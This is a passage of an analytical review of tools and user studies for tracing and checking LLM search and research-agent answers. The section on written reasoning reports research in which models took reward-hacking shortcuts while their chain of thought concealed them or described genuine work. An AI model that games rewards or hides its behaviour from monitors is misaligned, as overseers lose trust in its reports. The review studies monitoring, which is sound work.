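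*XGraphRAG* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for tracing such omissions. The user enters a question, the correct answer and the facts behind it. An LLM then writes two chains of reasoning, one for the system's answer and one for the correct answer. The user compares the graph items used in each chain to find any that the system's chain is missing or shouldn't include. Other views show the surrounding graph, its topics, and the LLM call that produced a given item.

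In the paper's example, the question asks which body had dealt with illegal content and misinformation about the Israel-Hamas conflict and was enforcing more than two digital laws. The system answered Meta, but the correct answer was the European Commission. (The question has a small fault of its own, since the evidence names only two laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act.)

The European Commission was in the graph but had no direct link to Israel or Hamas. The user traced this to a passage in which the subject changed and a pronoun replaced a name. The LLM had extracted the Commission from that passage without a description and had missed the relationship. It had also missed the Commission's enforcement of the two laws, which was explicit in a second passage. The topic summary therefore mentioned Meta and the laws but not the Commission.

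A developer who saw only the retrieved items might blame the search or the answering model when the fault was an incomplete graph. The museum example could go wrong in the same way. If the LLM extracted "annual pass, 52 euros" from E but left out "from 1 November", the merged entry might contain two prices and no way to choose between them. XGraphRAG acknowledges that its tool needs better support for facts that change over time.

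Both chains of reasoning need some caution. An LLM writes the chain for the correct answer after seeing that answer, so it is a plausible route to the answer rather than a record of what the system did. The items in the system's own chain also come from an LLM's account of what it used. The links from an entity back to a passage and an LLM call are more reliable because the software can record them as it builds the graph.

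### Whether the tools help people find faults

The three visual tools have user studies, but only one compared its tool with an alternative:

| | RAGExplorer | RAGTrace | XGraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 experts | 11 people, 4 of them RAG researchers | 14 RAG engineers or experts |
| Comparison tool | None | None | Kotaemon |
| Main results | Ratings and interviews | Ratings and interviews | Accuracy, time, ratings and interviews |

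RAGExplorer's four participants, two of whom had also taken part in its design study, spent 30 minutes working through the two case studies with guidance and exploring on their own. They rated the overview matrix 4.0 out of 5, and the flow diagram and the view of individual questions 4.75 each. Since the researchers guided them through cases with known explanations, the ratings don't show whether they would have found the faults themselves.

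Their comments are more useful than the scores. One felt lost among the configurations in the matrix and found the failure labels confusing. Another found a question that contradicted an earlier hypothesis and had to read many more to find out whether it was an exception. That is a weakness of moving from a flow diagram to single examples, because one vivid case can easily seem typical.

In the RAGTrace study, each participant chose three questions from a sample of 300 and tried to improve the answers of a system that used Llama3-70B. They rated their overall satisfaction at 6.18 out of 7, their own success at 16.7 out of 20, and the mental effort at 10.4 out of 20. One participant estimated that finding documents had become at least 80% more efficient, but the study did not compare RAGTrace with another tool.

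Cheng and colleagues chose not to have anyone else assess the repairs, arguing that participants set their own goals and that judgments of relevance and hallucination are subjective. This makes sense for open-ended tasks, but the questions came from Natural Questions, which has reference answers. The team could at least have counted correct answers before and after each repair, including on questions the participant hadn't seen.

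An outside check would have been valuable because people can draw the wrong lesson from a successful change. One participant concluded that embedding models are "unstable" and that trying different passages a few times may eventually produce the correct answer. This participant had been adding quotation marks and themes to the prompts, so the changed results may have come from the new wording. Participants also disagreed about repairs. One found that removing noisy documents improved precision more than adding context did, while another thought the ranking should handle the noise.

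The XGraphRAG study provides better evidence. Participants used both XGraphRAG and Kotaemon, a popular open-source interface, in random order, with identical graphs built from MultiHop-RAG. They were faster and more accurate with XGraphRAG on all six types of task. The reported *p*-values range from 0.00012 to 0.012, so differences this large would be unlikely if the tools worked equally well.

However, some of the advantage came from the choice of tasks. One task asked participants to explain why an LLM call had missed a relationship, but Kotaemon didn't show those calls. It also couldn't analyse relationships or topic summaries, which two other tasks required. The results for these three tasks mainly confirm that people need access to the relevant information.

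The tasks also divided the diagnosis into steps. In one, the researchers told participants that the system had failed to retrieve the entity "Google" and asked them to find the missing information related to it. In ordinary work, developers would first have to discover that this entity was the problem. Participants rated XGraphRAG lowest on ease of learning, at 3.53 out of 5, and several asked for a guided tutorial.

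## Traces: following an agent that searches many times

Deep research systems and web agents search repeatedly. The model reads results, decides what to look for next, opens pages, takes notes and searches again, sometimes for hours. Any fault possible in a single retrieval can occur in every round, and a mistake in one round affects the queries that follow. A developer trying to learn why the agent gave an answer needs its trace, the record of its queries, pages, actions and notes.

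### How an early page shapes a later answer

Suppose an agent looks up the price of the museum pass. It searches for "Harbour Museum annual pass" and finds C, the old blog post, which gives a price of 40 euros. In this version of the example, C also includes a complaint that the museum raises its prices every November. The agent then searches for "Harbour Museum price change November", finds notice E and answers "52 euros [E]".

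C influenced this answer, because without it the agent might never have looked for the notice. But C doesn't support the figure of 52, and the agent had no reason to cite it. C may not even have been in the context when the model wrote the answer.

Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InterDeepResearch*, describe a research run with two formulas:

$$a_{t+1}=f(\mathcal{A}_t,I_t),\qquad I_{t+1}=I_t\cup\{i_{t+1}\}$$

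Here $a_{t+1}$ is the next action, such as a search, $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the list of actions so far, and $I_t$ is all the information collected so far. The function $f$ stands for the agent or user who chooses the action. Each new piece of information $i_{t+1}$ is added to the collection and can affect every later choice.

The model can't keep receiving the whole collection, because its context has a limit and irrelevant text makes its work worse. After the agent in InterDeepResearch writes a note, the system replaces the full text of earlier search results and pages with pointers to it. When a new stage of the research begins, only milestones such as user messages and progress summaries stay in full. A summary might therefore still contain "prices usually rise in November" when the text of the blog post is no longer in the context.

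This is a problem for the ablation methods, which remove passages from the final context and so can't measure the influence of C if it is no longer there. A researcher would have to return to the point where the agent read C, remove it and let the agent carry on. The agent may choose different queries each time, so one rerun proves little. If the agent found E in nine out of ten runs with the blog post and in three out of ten without it, that would be fairly good evidence that the blog post mattered, but the comparison would take 20 runs.

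### What a trace records and who writes it

Software writes some parts of a trace and the model writes others:

| Record | Written by | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of actions | Software | The agent opened E | Whether E changed the answer |
| Links to visited pages | Software | Which pages to check | Which filters the agent used, and what the page contained then |
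| Written reasoning | The model, during the run | What the model wrote about E | Whether it acted for the reasons it gave |
| Summary of the run | The model, afterwards | How the model describes its work | Whether the description is accurate or leaves out important steps |

Commercial systems often show only part of an agent's trace. Pan and colleagues interviewed eight frequent users of deep research systems, one of whom complained that OpenAI's Deep Research showed that it was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for or reading. In a complete log, however, the few lines that matter may be hard to find among hundreds of others.

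### HANSEL: finding the pages needed to check an answer

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a log a reader needs to verify how an agent reached its answer. It examined 96 runs by web agents, which operate a browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. Two researchers spent about 20 hours marking the steps needed for verification.

| | Average per run | Needed to verify the answer |
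|---|---|---|
| Steps | 12.3 | 3.1 (25%) |
| Pages visited | 5.2 | 2.2 (42%) |

The rest were homepages, scrolling, failed clicks, blocked pages and abandoned searches. The agents used OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and solved only about 40% of the tasks on the two benchmarks, so the proportions may differ for the much stronger agents of late 2026.

The 25% also depends on what the reader wants to verify. The researchers marked the steps behind the agent's answer, but a reader who wants to know what the agent missed may need the other steps. If the agent had tried to open notice E, got an error page and gone back to the newspaper, the failed visit would count as clutter, even though it would be the most useful line in the log for the museum visitor.

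HANSEL is a tool that finds the important pages automatically and lets the user work with them:

1. Software converts the log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its written reasoning, its action and the page's address.
2. An LLM, GPT-5.4, receives the user's request, the agent's answer and the list. It picks the pages relevant to the answer, and the text or settings to highlight on each page.
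3. HANSEL opens these pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filters.
4. It highlights the evidence in red. The user can then click, type and change the filters.

Repeating the agent's actions matters because an ordinary link often opens a page without the agent's settings. In one task, the agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched Highland Park instead. A HANSEL user could spot the wrong location and correct it on the page while keeping the student filter and the sorting by price.

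The pages are live, however, so the user sees them as they are now. If the museum had updated its price page after the run, HANSEL would show 52 euros beside an answer of 48, and the user might think the agent had misread the page. A saved copy would avoid this confusion, but the user couldn't change the filters on it.

HANSEL selected 227 of the 497 pages in the 96 runs. Compared with the researchers' labels, its precision was 80.2% and its recall 86.3%, which works out to 182 correct pages, 45 unnecessary ones and 29 missed. Of the 532 passages and settings it highlighted, 446 were both visible on the page and relevant. In some of the other cases, the LLM highlighted something that came from reasoning and wasn't on the page.

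These figures measure agreement with human readers of the log. Zhang and colleagues describe the selected pages as the ones the agent relied on, but nobody removed a page and ran the agent again.

### Whether HANSEL helps people check an agent

In the experiment, 14 people each checked eight agent answers, four of which were wrong. They used HANSEL for half the tasks and an ordinary interface with the answer and source links for the other half. Both interfaces also included the full log. Participants had five minutes per task and could accept the agent's answer or submit a different one.

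| | HANSEL | Ordinary interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for correct submissions | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Correct submissions | 46 of 56 (82.1%) | 42 of 56 (75.0%) |
| Correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.82 |

The time saving is well supported. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people, the study estimated that HANSEL saved 43 seconds on correct submissions and 45 seconds on all submissions. The recordings suggest that participants were faster because they needed to leave the tool less often. In half of their correct trials with HANSEL, they never had to leave it, whereas with the ordinary interface they nearly always opened a separate browser and often repeated the agent's steps by hand.

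The accuracy result is much weaker. The difference is only four submissions (*p* = 0.29), and a gap at least this large would be quite common if the two interfaces were equally good. Based on the estimate and its standard error, the 95% range for the odds of a correct submission with HANSEL runs from about half to more than seven times the odds with the other interface. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people checked answers faster with HANSEL, but it is too small to show whether HANSEL made them more or less accurate.

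Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. When the agent was wrong, HANSEL users submitted a wrong answer in 9 of 28 trials. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether those actions were right. Participants knew that a researcher was watching and wanted correct answers, so they may have been more careful than they would be at home.

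### Atlas: keeping the abandoned directions in view

HANSEL prompts its LLM to discard plans that the agent abandoned, but *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. The tool is for researchers who leave an agent to search the literature, propose hypotheses and run experiments, and who return when it has finished.

The main view is a tree with the research question at its root. Each node is one turn by the agent, and the branches show which directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out, and why. Opening a node shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step relates to the question. Six other views arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings, for example in a table or on a timeline. Users can follow links from these items back to the tree.

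To evaluate Atlas, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent investigated each question for 84 minutes on average. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a chat window with a document viewer. A typical run contained 170 papers and other items, 22 directions that the agent had deferred and 6 that it had ruled out.

Participants gave Atlas a median of 6.0 out of 7 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas (8.8 against 12.0 on a 20-point scale). The chat window contained the same deferred and abandoned directions, but participants had trouble finding them in the long narration.

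All these measures are self-reported. The study didn't test whether participants understood the decisions correctly or found more errors. The two interfaces also displayed different runs, and those in the chat window contained more items on average (190 against 151), which may explain part of the extra workload. Three participants preferred the chat window for keeping track of where they were.

Six participants then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One of them had the impression from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

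Even so, much of the tree is the agent's own account. Under the published prompts, the agent must list two or three deferred directions in at least two of the five phases of each research cycle. If each turn is one phase, this requirement alone would produce roughly 13 to 19 of the 22 deferred directions observed in an average run of 16 turns. Some of these may be alternatives the agent really considered, but others may exist only because the prompt required a list.

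The agent's stated reasons need similar caution. If the museum agent had recorded "Ruled out: notice E, because it has no date", the entry would alert the reader to the notice, which is useful even if the missing date had nothing to do with the agent's choice.

### Scoring the run as well as the answer

Few people have time to review every run, so developers also score runs automatically. Most benchmarks check only the final answer. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that this rewards agents that reach the right answer by a wasteful or unsound route. They propose a score for the whole run $H$:

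$$U(H)=\text{correct}\times E(H)^{\omega_E}\times C(H)^{\omega_C}$$

The first factor is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. $E$ measures efficiency, and $C$ combines how well the cited evidence supports the answer with how quickly the agent recovers from misleading information. The exponents set how much each counts.

For the evidence part, a language model estimates the probability that each claim follows from its citations, and the score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.60 but a geometric mean of 0.20, so one unsupported claim sharply lowers the score. Like the citation audits, this tests whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the agent used those pages.

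The efficiency part would work poorly on the museum question. It counts an action as informative if the text it finds is closer to the correct answer, by embedding similarity, than anything the agent had found before. If the similarity to "An annual pass costs 52 euros" were 0.90 for price page A and 0.88 for notice E, opening E after A would count as no progress, although only E has the right price. The total score also can't distinguish a run that nearly succeeded from one that never came close, because every wrong answer scores 0.

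### Written reasoning as evidence of what the model did

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Readers may take this text as an explanation of where the answer came from, and sometimes it is informative. One agent in the HANSEL dataset had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to the Mummers Museum in Philadelphia. Its reasoning included the words "Answering using domain knowledge", which was consistent with the log, where no page supported its answer.

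OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's written reasoning can be far more effective for detecting reward hacking than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. In the study, GPT-4o read the reasoning of another model, o3-mini, during programming tasks.

How far this holds depends on how a company trains the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on it:

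| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words related to shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the model was behaving better, when it was probably taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Google notes that the run was small and not part of any production model.

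The 61% makes the effect on monitoring look larger than it was. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. The model seems to have used fewer tell-tale words, or milder ones, for the shortcuts it still mentioned. A careful reader could have caught nearly two thirds of the shortcuts even at the end of training. But reasoning that didn't mention a shortcut had become weaker evidence that the model hadn't taken one.

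*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) reports a more direct mismatch in open models. In the training runs that included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original version, the models learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described really solving the problem. The penalty may have preserved the original style of reasoning while the behaviour changed.

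These experiments show that training can change the reasoning a model writes without a matching change in what it does. For example, a search company that wanted answers based on sources might penalise phrases such as "I already know this", and the model could stop writing the phrase but still answer from memory. None of the experiments tested how models use sources, so we can't infer from them how often a search agent writes "according to the museum's notice" when the figure came from somewhere else.

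Some statements in the agent's reasoning are easy to check against the log, such as "I opened the museum's price page". Testing a statement such as "I preferred the newspaper because it was more recent" requires an experiment. A developer could give the newspaper article an older date and rerun the agent several times from that step. If the agent still preferred the newspaper, the article's date probably wasn't the reason.

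### Steering an agent while it works

Some tools let users act on the trace before the run finishes. All eight people Pan and colleagues interviewed wanted this. One described watching "helplessly" as an agent strayed from the intended direction, because the system accepted no corrections until it had written its report.

InterDeepResearch lets the user interrupt the agent at any time, quote something from its notes and send new instructions. The screen shows the agent's running commentary, a graph of which actions depended on which information, and cards with the full text of pages and notes. When the user selects a statement and clicks "Trace", an LLM works backwards through the graph to find the evidence for it. Because the LLM looks for support, tracing "52 euros" would probably lead to E and not to the blog post that prompted the search.

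In the paper's demonstration, a recruiter called Alice wants a list of Chinese founders in one batch of companies at Y Combinator, a start-up programme. She sees the agent searching haphazardly, stops it and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later she notices a series of "file not found" errors, compares the company names with the list and finds that the agent has invented some of the names. She quotes the list and tells the agent to follow it strictly. Alice found the problem because the log contained the failed page visits, which HANSEL would have filtered out.

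Yang and Weng (2025) describe existing agents as "fire-and-forget" and give users more direct control in *ResearStudio*. Their agent keeps its plan in a live document, and the user can pause the run, edit the plan or the code, run commands and resume. Participants in the InterDeepResearch study asked for similar controls, one to delete specific parts of the context and another to edit earlier information. In the museum case, a user with these controls could correct the note "price: 48 euros" before the agent based further searches on it.

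The evidence that steering improves answers is weak. Fifteen frequent users of deep research systems tried InterDeepResearch and rated it an average of 4.4 out of 5 for flexible steering and 4.8 for transparency of the process, but the study didn't compare it with another tool. InterDeepResearch and ResearStudio also did well on standard benchmarks, but without help from users, so these results show only that the agents work well alone. The experiments with planted hypotheses suggest that a user can also steer an agent in the wrong direction.

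Steering also takes attention. Zhang and colleagues object that people delegate tedious work so that they don't have to watch it. As a compromise, the agent in Atlas is instructed to pause during long unattended runs when it reaches an important decision that a reasonable person might make differently. It raises the decision with the user, waits briefly, and follows a default agreed in advance if nobody replies. This works only if the agent recognises that it has a decision to make, and an agent that had found 48 euros on two separate pages would probably see no decision to raise.

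## Reliance: whether readers check sources and judge answers better

Most people who use LLM search will never steer an agent or read its trace. They see an answer with a few links, which help only if they use them. Someone who reads "48 euros [B]" may say the answer looks reliable (trust), open the cited newspaper article (checking), bring exactly 48 euros to the museum (reliance) and have the wrong price (accuracy).

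These four don't always go together. A person can distrust an answer and still use it because they have no time to look further. Relying on a correct answer is the right choice, so a tool that only makes people more suspicious can do harm. Most researchers want to reduce overreliance, in which people accept wrong answers.

The usual case for showing sources goes like this:

1. The answer displays its sources.
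2. Readers therefore check them.
3. Readers who check find the errors.
4. Readers who find errors change what they do.

In the museum example, the third step fails even for a careful reader, because B contains the same wrong price. The main experiments mostly gave people accurate evidence, so they tested the argument under more favorable conditions.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides the best public figure on everyday use. It analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults, who made 68,879 different Google searches. Of these searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary.

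| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% may be somewhat too low, because Pew recorded at most three source links per summary and collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, by which time some links had probably changed. The comparison between 8% and 15% is observational. Summaries appeared for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of searches with one or two, and people may click less after longer searches even without a summary.

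A click is also an imperfect sign of checking. The visitor might open the museum's page to buy a pass, or check the price in the ordinary results further down without clicking anything.

Google now gives website owners click data for AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites, whose combined click-through rate from the two features was less than half their rate from web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some other site owners saw lower rates than in ordinary search, some saw the same and some saw higher.

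Pew's 1% covers clicks on any of the recorded links in a summary, so it isn't comparable with a single site's click-through rate. If a summary cites eight pages and half its readers open exactly one of them, the average page gets a click from about 6% of readers.

*AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) gives a much higher figure. In data from the market-research company GWI, daily users of AI Overviews clicked sources at a rate of 50%, and occasional users at 14%. GWI is best known for consumer surveys, so these figures probably reflect what people say they do. Someone who sees five overviews a day and opens a source from one in a hundred would click about every three weeks, and could truthfully say they click on sources.

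Southern's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (2026) describes an experiment that found no sign that AI summaries remove only idle clicks and leave the attentive ones. Visitors who clicked from search results with summaries and those who clicked from results without them showed no measurable difference in how often they left immediately, how long they stayed or how often they returned to the search.

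Not checking can be sensible, though. Suppose a service answers correctly 95% of the time, a check takes one minute, and a check catches half of the errors. A reader who checks every answer would spend 40 minutes on average to catch one error. That is a poor use of time if the error costs four euros at a museum, but not if it concerns the dose of a medicine. Click data can't show whether people check the answers that matter most to them.

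### What citations do to trust

People may trust an answer more because it has citations, even if they never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this with 303 people in March 2024 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Each person typed ten questions of their own into a website, which sent them to ChatGPT and showed up to three sentences of the reply. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the person's group.

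The website found the citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer. Some participants instead received links for other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10.

People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The comparison treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the difference is less certain than the statistics suggest.

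Participants also trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. But the citations appeared only as numbers such as [1], and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address, which they did for just 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%). In the other answers, random and relevant citations looked the same, so the difference in trust must come from the few answers people checked or from differences between the groups unrelated to the citations.

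According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when citations were random. The main text directly compares uncited answers only with answers whose random citations people had checked. The answers with checked citations averaged 7.55 and the uncited answers averaged 7.73, a difference that could easily be chance. Random citations therefore seem to stop raising trust once people check them, but few people did.

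Those who checked also reported lower trust. Ding and colleagues see this as support for a theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so doubt leads people to check. Checking could also lower trust, since a person who finds an irrelevant link has good reason to trust the answer less.

The "[B]" citation may make the price seem more trustworthy to the museum visitor, even if they don't check the source. That added trust is sometimes undeserved. In the largest audit of AI Overviews, cited pages failed to support about one claim in nine.

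### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did with answers as well as how they felt about them. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time.

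The responses came in four formats: the answer alone, the answer with a paragraph of supporting detail (which the paper calls an explanation), the answer with three links, and the answer with both. Every participant saw each format twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they submitted Theta's answer as their own.

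| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

In the first column, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The study used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

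Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. When answers had no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The 6-point rise isn't statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects is (*p* = 0.002). Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although more than two thirds still accepted the wrong answer.

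They helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on at least one link in 26% of the tasks that had links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, their own accuracy was as follows:

| | Submitted the right answer |
|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 37.0% |

Even after opening a source, people kept the wrong answer 63% of the time. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so this result seriously weakens the argument for showing sources. Some people may have opened a page without finding the right sentence, or read it less carefully than Theta's confident reply.

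We also can't attribute the whole gain from 24% to 37% to clicking, because participants chose whether to click, and careful people may both click more and answer better. The smaller gap between the first two rows could well be due to chance.

The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. People were most accurate with sources alone when Theta was wrong, and with sources plus an explanation when it was right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, sources plus an explanation would be better overall once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would be right in 74% of cases with both and 69% with sources alone. They would be right in 90% of cases if they accepted every answer, so making people reject more answers helps only if the answers they reject are wrong.

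Participants were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, with 69.7% accepting it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. One response from Theta, for example, included the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

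Before this experiment, the team watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a more or less faithful account of how it had reached the answer. One thought a citation implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". The citation audits can't justify that inference, because a source can support an answer without having influenced it.

### When the evidence is already on the screen

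To check a linked source, a reader has to leave the answer, load another page and find the relevant passage. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made this much easier in *Show me the evidence*. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents that each opened in the same window with one click. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

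In this set-up, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

The gap of nearly 38 percentage points is much larger than the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the location of the evidence may not explain the difference. The questions were different, and "do more research" is an easy choice for anyone in doubt. Participants also chose it for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

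The task also encouraged checking. After each decision, the researchers asked which information the participant had used and listed "evidence" among the options. In early trials, people focused so much on the documents that they ignored the AI, so the team changed the question and added the time limit to get them to consider the AI again. These conditions are good for reading evidence, but few people have them during ordinary searches, such as looking up the price of a museum pass.

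Warren and colleagues also compared three kinds of explanation. One justified the verdict with quotations from the evidence, another used quotations to explain why the AI was more or less certain, and the third only restated the verdict and its certainty. Participants followed the AI about equally often in all three groups, but 83% of those who saw only the restated verdict and certainty opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations can therefore reduce how much people read, and in this study they did so without making people noticeably more willing to accept wrong verdicts.

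The certainty figure did affect decisions. People used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the AI's stated certainty was above 50%, and 46.5% of the time when it was lower. The researchers had balanced the claims so that verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be correct, which suggests that a percentage can influence people even when it is uninformative. However, the study used only eight claims, so their content may explain some of the difference.

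People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also reports that they followed the AI's advice more often overall (0.43) but less often within each of the three groups. These results are hard to reconcile because trust did not differ clearly between the groups, so one of the correlations may have been reported with the wrong sign.

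Participants complained that the documents didn't name their publishers. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, or trusted it more because it contained statistics. Readers could likewise trust a blog more because its prices are precise, even if they are outdated.

In the doctoral thesis that includes this study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) separates three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them reach a goal, such as making a correct decision. "The newspaper gives the price as 48 euros" is a plausible explanation for the museum answer and may also be faithful, but it isn't useful to someone who needs the current price.

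### PaperTrail: lower trust but no less reliance

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, tested whether more detailed evidence changes what people do with a text. Their tool is for researchers who ask an LLM about a set of papers. Ordinary citations tell them where to look, but don't show which important findings the answer left out. PaperTrail compares the answer with the papers claim by claim:

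1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paragraph of the papers and lists its claims. Software then collects sentences that closely resemble each claim as possible evidence.
2. When the user asks a question, an LLM writes an answer and another splits it into claims and evidence.
3. The system selects the paper claims relevant to the question, and an LLM pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same thing. It flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if its cosine similarity to the paper evidence is below 0.55.

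Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim from a paper, along with its evidence. A side panel lists the relevant paper claims, showing those the answer includes in teal and those it omits in red. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

This could help with the museum question if notice E were in the collection. "52 euros from 1 November" might appear in red as an omitted claim, whereas a citation to B would not reveal it. But the LLM might pair the two prices by mistake, and sentences that differ only in the figure would probably be similar enough to avoid the "unsupported" flag.

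The red list also needs careful reading, because a short answer has to leave out many relevant claims. A researcher could lose trust in a good summary just because the list is long.

In a test on biomedical abstracts where people had marked the claims, PaperTrail found 88% of them, and 63% of the claims it extracted matched a marked one. The second figure is low partly because PaperTrail splits sentences into smaller claims than the annotators did. The paper reports no similar test of the matching or the flags, and the team chose the 0.55 threshold by trying it on five examples. So we don't know how much of the caution that PaperTrail caused was justified.

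In the study, 26 NASA scientists and engineers each edited two LLM-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism from reviewers. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other. In the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer opened the exact source text. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per draft.

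The researchers defined reliance as the share of the draft that participants left alone:

$$\text{reliance}=1-\frac{\text{words added, removed or replaced}}{\text{words in the longer version}}$$

The researchers first removed common words such as "the" and reduced the remaining words to their basic forms. A score of 1 means that the participant made no substantive changes.

| | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail | *p* |
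|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | 0.838 |
| Clicks on source features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |

Trust fell, but participants didn't edit more. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but a *p*-value of 0.137 doesn't justify that.

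### Why lower trust didn't lead to more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues mainly blame a lack of time and mental energy. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. The researchers add that people tend to rely on quick judgments. They also note that nobody told participants whether an edit had improved the text, so participants had little chance to learn when their doubts were justified.

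Time pressure is a plausible explanation, but it applied to both interfaces. The evidence for mental effort as an explanation is weaker, since participants rated the workload almost the same for both. They found PaperTrail harder to use, though, and one complained that it was cluttered on a small laptop screen.

Another suggestion is that PaperTrail reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the LLM more tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail this relationship nearly disappeared (0.06). That fits the suggestion, but the team calculated dozens of correlations, so a few would probably look strong by chance.

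A simpler explanation is that PaperTrail marked claims in the chat answers, not in the draft participants had to edit. Participants who noticed an unsupported claim in an answer still had to work out whether the draft contained a similar problem. Marks in the draft might have had more effect.

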